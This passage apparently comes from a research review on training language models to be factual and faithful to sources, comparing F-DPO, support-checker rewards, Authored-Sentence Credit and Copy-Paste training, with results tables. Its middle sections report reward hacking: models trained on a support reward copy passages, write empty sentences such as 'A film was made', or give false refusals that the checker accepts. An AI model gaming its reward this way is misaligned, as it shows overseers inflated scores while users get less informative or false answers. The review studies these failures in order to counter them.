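where m is the difference in log-probability gaps from the ordinary DPO loss, h is 1 if only the rejected answer contains errors and 0 otherwise, and k was 100 in the main experiment. Under ordinary DPO, a pair has less influence on training as the model learns to favour the chosen answer. Subtracting k delays this, so the model keeps learning from these pairs for longer. Pairs with equal labels work as in ordinary DPO, and the model can still learn from them what people prefer.

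GPT-4o mini then scored the trained models' answers for factuality and helpfulness, each from 0 to 10. The "error rate" below is the share of answers that scored under 5 for factuality.

| Model | Error rate: start | Error rate: DPO | Error rate: F-DPO | Helpfulness: start | Helpfulness: DPO | Helpfulness: F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 7.90 | 8.13 | 8.43 |
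| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 4.76 | 5.92 | 7.07 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 7.21 | 7.33 | 8.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 5.57 | 6.36 | 7.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.51 | 5.02 | 6.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 7.30 | 7.34 | 7.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 6.79 | 6.98 | 7.23 |

Ordinary DPO made all seven models more helpful and five of them less factual. F-DPO produced fewer errors than DPO in every case, although Gemma-2-2B still made more errors than at the start. F-DPO also raised helpfulness more than DPO did, so in this test the extra term did not lower the measure closest to preference.

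Both parts of the method helped for most models. For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping labels alone reduced DPO's error rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, the extra weight alone reduced it to 3.2%, and both together to 0.8%. For Gemma-2-9B, swapping labels alone worked slightly better than the full method.

There are good reasons to doubt that F-DPO would avoid a loss in preference more generally. GPT-4o mini supplied the training labels and both sets of scores, so F-DPO may partly have trained models to write what GPT-4o mini scores highly. A judge that detects an error may also give the answer a lower helpfulness score, in which case fewer errors would raise both scores. The judge also scored answers one at a time rather than choosing between them. Finally, the planted errors may have made the training data unlike ordinary preference data, which could exaggerate the harm done by DPO or the benefit of correcting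 it.

On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts with the same judge, the differences were much smaller. F-DPO's average helpfulness score was within 0.25 points of DPO's for six of the seven models, and 0.49 points higher for the smallest Llama model. Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with F-DPO than with DPO on both helpfulness, which fell from 8.21 to 8.00, and factuality, with its error rate rising from 2.0% to 3.0%. Chaduvula and colleagues nonetheless describe this model as a local trade-off between the two.

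TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, does not rely on GPT-4o mini as a judge. Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer for 50.0% of questions at the start, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. F-DPO therefore seems to improve factuality and not just the judge's scores, at least for this model.

GPT-4o mini judged the answers without checking them against a cited source, so these results concern factuality, not support. The experiment shows that relabelling pairs can change what a model learns from DPO. To apply the method to citations, a developer would have to replace the factuality labels with labels from a support checker.

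### The missing comparison

To measure directly how much rewarding support reduces preference, researchers would need three versions of the same model: the starting version, one trained only on a preference signal, and one trained on that signal plus a support term. A checker not used in training would score support, and people or an unrelated model judge would choose between the versions' answers. None of the four experiments above combines all of these.

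| Study | Main reward or training signal | Term added | Independent check of support | Choice between answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roit and colleagues | None during reinforcement learning | Entailment with the source | Yes: raters and a different checker | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Correct answers | Support from the cited passages | Yes: GPT-5.5 and physicians | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Correct answers, format and choice of documents | Model judge's faithfulness checks | Partly: people checked a sample of the judge's verdicts | No |
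| Chaduvula and colleagues | Preference pairs | Factuality labels | No: they measured factuality | No: separate helpfulness scores |

El and Zou's sales, election and social media tasks would suit such an experiment, because each text has one source and the simulated audience already chooses between versions. Researchers could add a support penalty to the audience's vote and repeat the training with several values of μ. This would produce a real frontier like the one in the four-draft example, with win rates in place of average preference scores.

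A loss in preference could be hard to detect. El and Zou's trained models gained at most 7.5 points over an even split, and a win rate from 1,024 test texts has a margin of error of up to about 3 points. A penalty could therefore remove a third of a typical gain without producing a clear difference. The experiment would need several thousand texts and should test the preference-only and penalised models directly against each other.

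## Can a model satisfy the support checker without becoming more faithful?

The easiest way to earn a support reward is to copy the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, warned that an entailment score "can easily be gamed", because a document always entails its own first sentence. The copying program that Gao and colleagues later tested got nearly perfect citation scores in much the same way. Maynez and colleagues recommended combining the score with a measure of overlap with human-written summaries.

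They also used the score to choose between four models' summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, keeping the one with the highest entailment probability. The share of fully supported summaries rose from 26.9% for the best single model to 31.5%, while word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-1) fell from 38.4 to 35.9. At least part of that fall was unavoidable, because the other three models had much lower overlap to begin with. The models didn't change in this test, so they couldn't have learned to copy.

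Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured how much copying alone can raise a model's faithfulness ratings. They sorted training examples by how many of the reference summary's words came from the source, and trained a separate headline-writing model on each quarter. The model trained on the quarter with the least copying took 50% of its words from the source, and human raters judged 72% of its headlines faithful. With the most copying, 87% of the words came from the source and 89% of the headlines were judged faithful.

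These models provide a baseline for methods meant to improve faithfulness. One such method, which drops the training examples that a model finds hardest to fit, produced 87.2% faithful headlines, up from 83.3% for ordinary training. But it also copied more, and interpolating between the simple models gives about 87.8% at the same level of copying, so a developer could have done as well just by choosing training examples with more copying. Ladhak and colleagues did improve on the baseline by generating several headlines for each article and using a checker to select the least copied one that it accepted. These headlines were slightly more faithful than those from ordinary training (84.2% compared with 83.3%) and copied less (65% of words instead of 76%).

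### Why copying raises the reward

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham and colleagues studied the same problem in long answers written from retrieved passages. They call a sentence "copied" if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more words that appear verbatim in the passages, and "authored" otherwise. The reward R is the share of an answer's sentences that the checker accepts.

Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. The checker accepts a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones. Then

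R = (n_c s_c + n_a s_a) / n

If ρ = n_c / n is the share of sentences that are copied, this becomes

R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

With s_a and s_c fixed, R therefore rises linearly as the model copies more, if the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones. Pham and colleagues found that the checker did so for all four models they tested, on all four sets of questions.

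For example, they had Qwen3.5-9B answer questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers. The checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences the model wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied from its sources. At those rates, an answer with 30% copied sentences would earn an average reward of 0.88, and one with 70% would earn 0.92, even though the model's own sentences would be no more reliable. The incentive to copy disappears only if the model's own sentences become as well supported as its quotations.

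The checker reasonably favours copied sentences. In human labels for about 131,000 sentences, 1.9% of copied sentences contained errors, compared with 12.2% of authored ones. A model that copies more becomes more faithful in the sense used here, because the sources support more of its text. But the reward can rise without the model getting better at writing supported sentences of its own or at answering the question.

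### What models learned from the reward

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways, and the table shows the results on ASQA. "Empty" is the share of supported authored sentences that the checker would also accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the text.

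| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

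Without a penalty, GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum of 100, but the answers became short quotations that left out much of what the questions asked for. In the end, 81% of them contained no authored sentence. Llama-3.1-8B reached a higher reward, 99.8, with almost no copying. It learned to write sentences such as "A film was made", and its answers contained only 0.5% of the expected short answers.

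The KL penalty kept Qwen's copying near its starting level, but the answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. A stronger penalty would weaken these effects, but it would also limit improvements in the writing, because it depends only on how far the model moves from its starting point.

The copy penalty subtracts λc from the reward, where c is the share of the answer's words that are copied. Pham and colleagues set λ to the difference between s_c and s_a in the model's own training samples, so that copying would no longer raise the reward on average. The penalty reduced copying, but the model then declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions.

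Many of those refusals were probably unfaithful. The reward could not have reached 92.0 unless the checker accepted most of them, yet across all models and question sets, 47% of the refusals after this training were on questions the passages at least partly answered. In one example, a passage stated that California does not tax winnings from its own lottery but taxes those from elsewhere. Asked about the tax rate, models trained with either penalty replied that the passages did not contain the answer. If the checker accepts such a reply, it rewards a false statement about the source, whereas a copied sentence at least repeats the source.

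DPO also increased copying. Pham and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only pairs of answers with nearly equal shares of copied words, but copying still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%. However, favouring copied text in the training pairs does not always improve support scores more than other ways of choosing pairs. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023) reports that, for long scientific summaries, using copied summaries as good examples and reworded ones as bad examples improved faithfulness scores by 0.131, compared with an average of 0.133 across all the ways of choosing examples.

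### Authored-Sentence Credit

GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so it can't separate a grounded sentence, meaning a supported one that is neither copied nor empty, from a quotation beside it. In samples from the untrained models, it would have made 75.5% of the grounded sentences it affected more probable, but also 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones. Pham and colleagues' alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

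- Copying: less than half of its words are in verbatim matches with the passages.
- Emptiness: the checker does not accept it from the question alone.
- Support: the checker gives it a probability p above 0.5 of support from the passages.

The credit is then 1 − ln p / ln 0.5, which rises from 0 at p = 0.5 to 1 at p = 1. A sentence that fails any test gets 0. ASC turns credits into advantages with GRPO's formula, but applies it to all the sentences sampled for a question instead of to whole answers.

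Suppose the question is "How was the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics divided?" and the only passage reads: "The academy gave half of the 1903 physics prize to Henri Becquerel and split the rest equally between Pierre and Marie Curie." In this invented example, the model samples two answers. (The experiments used eight.)

| Answer | Sentence | p | Credit | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
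| 1 | The academy gave half of the 1903 physics prize to Henri Becquerel. | 0.99 | 0 (copied) | +1 | −0.80 |
| 1 | The 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics was divided. | 0.97 | 0 (empty) | +1 | −0.80 |
| 1 | Marie Curie's own share was a quarter. | 0.80 | 0.68 | +1 | +0.89 |
| 2 | Three scientists shared the prize. | 0.95 | 0.93 | −1 | +1.51 |
| 2 | Becquerel was the oldest of them. | 0.05 | 0 (unsupported) | −1 | −0.80 |

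Under GRPO, the first answer gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 0.5, so training would reinforce the empty sentence and discourage the sentence about three scientists. The model could also raise the second answer's reward to 1 by deleting its last sentence. Under ASC, training reinforces only the two grounded sentences.

In this example, the copied sentence answers the question most directly, but ASC gives it the same credit as the unsupported one. ASC also doesn't check whether a sentence is relevant. In the lottery example, the model trained with ASC correctly explained the tax rules, then added a sentence about choosing between a single cash payment and an annuity.

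### Fewer errors and more content

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which they had not used in training. They judged authored sentences with a model from a different family than the checker. ASC lowered the error rate of authored sentences in all 20 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 38%. The number of supported authored sentences per answer also rose in every combination, by a median of 46%.

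The error rate alone would not have been enough to identify the best method. The table gives averages over the five question sets for Qwen3.5-9B. The "sentence reward" scores each sentence separately, as ASC does, but rewards any supported sentence, including copied and empty ones. All the trained versions also had a KL penalty.

| Training | Authored sentences with errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
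|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty has the lowest error rate because the model rarely attempts an answer. The sentence reward is a closer competitor to ASC. For the other three models, its average error rate was slightly lower than ASC's, and it increased copying by a median of only 3.8 points. Pham and colleagues exclude a result from their error-rate ranking if copying rises by more than 3 points. Under that rule, ASC has the lowest eligible error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations, but with a 10-point limit it has the lowest in only 8. The stronger argument for ASC is therefore that it produces more supported content, a result that doesn't depend on the limit.

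Two human annotators confirmed that the errors had become less common. For each of 250 questions that ask for simple explanations, they checked one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before ASC training and one from after it. The share they found unsupported fell from 33.2% to 24.8% (p = 0.01), a relative reduction of 25%. Measured with the judge model, the reduction for the same model and question set was 38%. The improvement seems real, but it may be smaller than the judge model's ratings suggest.

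There is little sign that the model learned to change just enough words to pass the copy test it was trained against. After ASC, 9.2% of authored sentences fell just below the copying limit, down from 11.3% before training. However, the test matches exact strings, so it counts a close paraphrase as authored, and a model trained for longer might still learn to exploit this.

### Preference for the trained answers

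Two model judges, Gemma-4-31B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, compared whole answers from the trained and untrained models. Each had the passages and judged every pair of answers in both orders. Their instructions were to treat unsupported claims as serious errors and not to reward length or favour either quotation or original wording. A tie counts as half a win, so 50% means no overall preference.

| Training | Reward (83.5 before training) | Win rate against the untrained model: Gemma | Win rate against the untrained model: Mistral |
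|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.7 | 43.6% | 43.4% |
| Copy penalty | 90.2 | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| Sentence reward | 92.2 | 49.5% | 48.0% |
| ASC | 90.6 | 51.0% | 49.1% |

GRPO with a KL penalty raised the reward more than ASC did, but the judges preferred the original answers to GRPO's more often than the reverse. They liked ASC's answers about as much as the originals. The drop in preference therefore depended on how the model earned the reward. Refusals probably explain much of the drop, because the judges' instructions treated declining an answerable question as a failure. Using the sentence reward, a fairly simple change to GRPO, led to little or no drop.

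The annotators also compared 75 pairs of answers. They preferred ASC's answer in 22 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, and the other 41 were ties. A difference that small could be due to chance, but like the judges' verdicts, it gives no sign that ASC's answers were worse.

In terms of the earlier four-draft example, these models could write the fifth kind of draft, one both popular and well supported, and ASC made it more common. So better support does not necessarily make answers less popular, at least for models of up to 9 billion parameters that are given the passages. Training used no preference signal and started from general instruction-following models, not ones that had just learned to embellish for an audience. The judges could also check claims against the passages, unlike the simulated customers in El and Zou's experiments. It is unknown how much of those customers' approval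 a model would keep after training with ASC.

ASC made the models less likely to refuse when refusing was right. The untrained models declined 575 questions, and the judge found that the passages lacked the answer to 85% of them. After ASC, the models answered most of the questions they had rightly declined. In a sample of 181 such cases, ASC's answer had a win rate of only 32.3% against the original refusal. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate objective for justified refusals.

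### When copying is the aim

Readers sometimes want the source's own words. In medicine or law, a small change of wording can change the meaning, and a reader can find a quotation in the source with a text search. Long, Wu and colleagues therefore trained models to copy more from the source in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025).

The training data came from prompts that produce three kinds of heavily copied answer. The first contains only sentences selected from the source and put in order, and the second adds short transitions. For the third, a model revises its draft in response to criticism until enough of the text is copied. Answers that scored poorly for support, copying, relevance or fluency were discarded, and a model judge ranked the rest. The top-ranked answer became the chosen answer in DPO pairs, with other copied answers and ordinary answers as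 the rejected ones. This took only 365 questions with their source passages.

The main test, FaithEval, asks a model a question about a passage that contradicts a known fact. The model passes if its answer follows the passage. Copy-Paste training produced accuracies of 89.3% to 92.8% with three base models, 12.2 to 24.5 percentage points above the best competing method for each. These figures don't rely on a support checker that copied text could easily satisfy.

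Two features of the training may have contributed to the gain. Long and colleagues drew 241 of their 365 training questions from FaithEval. They excluded those questions from the test, but the model had still trained on the same kind of task. Where the correct answer was known, they also added it to the chosen response and added wrong answers to the rejected copied responses, so the model learned more than a preference for copying. The method also beat most competitors on another set of questions about altered facts, none of which were used in training. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 83.6% on the simplest of these questions, compared with 74.4% for the best competing method not trained on that set.

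Copying helps only if the model selects the right text. Long and colleagues compared their Copy-Paste training with CoCoLex, which encourages copying as the model generates each word. In a typical CoCoLex response, 99% of the text came from the source, but only 17.9% of its FaithEval responses contained the expected answer. With Copy-Paste training, the model copied about 84% of its text and included the expected answer 37.2% of the time. That score is still low, partly because the test requires an exact match with a long reference answer.

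Strict copying can also make text less fluent. When Mistral-7B could only rearrange source sentences, its answers averaged a perplexity of 47, compared with 27 for ordinary answers. Perplexity measures how unexpected the wording is to a language model, so lower is better. Revising the draft to increase copying avoided this problem. Those answers averaged 21, and their support scores were almost as high as with strict copying. But Long and colleagues did not ask people which answers they preferred.

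The benefit was largest when the source answered the question directly. Copy-Paste training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9% on medical questions that experts had readily agreed on. On questions where the experts had first disagreed, its accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell slightly. Long and colleagues suggest that ambiguous sources may contain no passage that settles the question. They also warn that a model trained to copy will repeat a source's errors and biases, which raises its score on FaithEval.

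Pham and colleagues' results cast doubt on their suggestion that an ordinary support reward is enough for applications that need quotation. The reward taught Qwen3.5-9B to quote, but it taught Llama-3.1-8B to write vague sentences such as "A film was made." A developer who wants quotations would do better to reward copying explicitly, together with relevance to the question.
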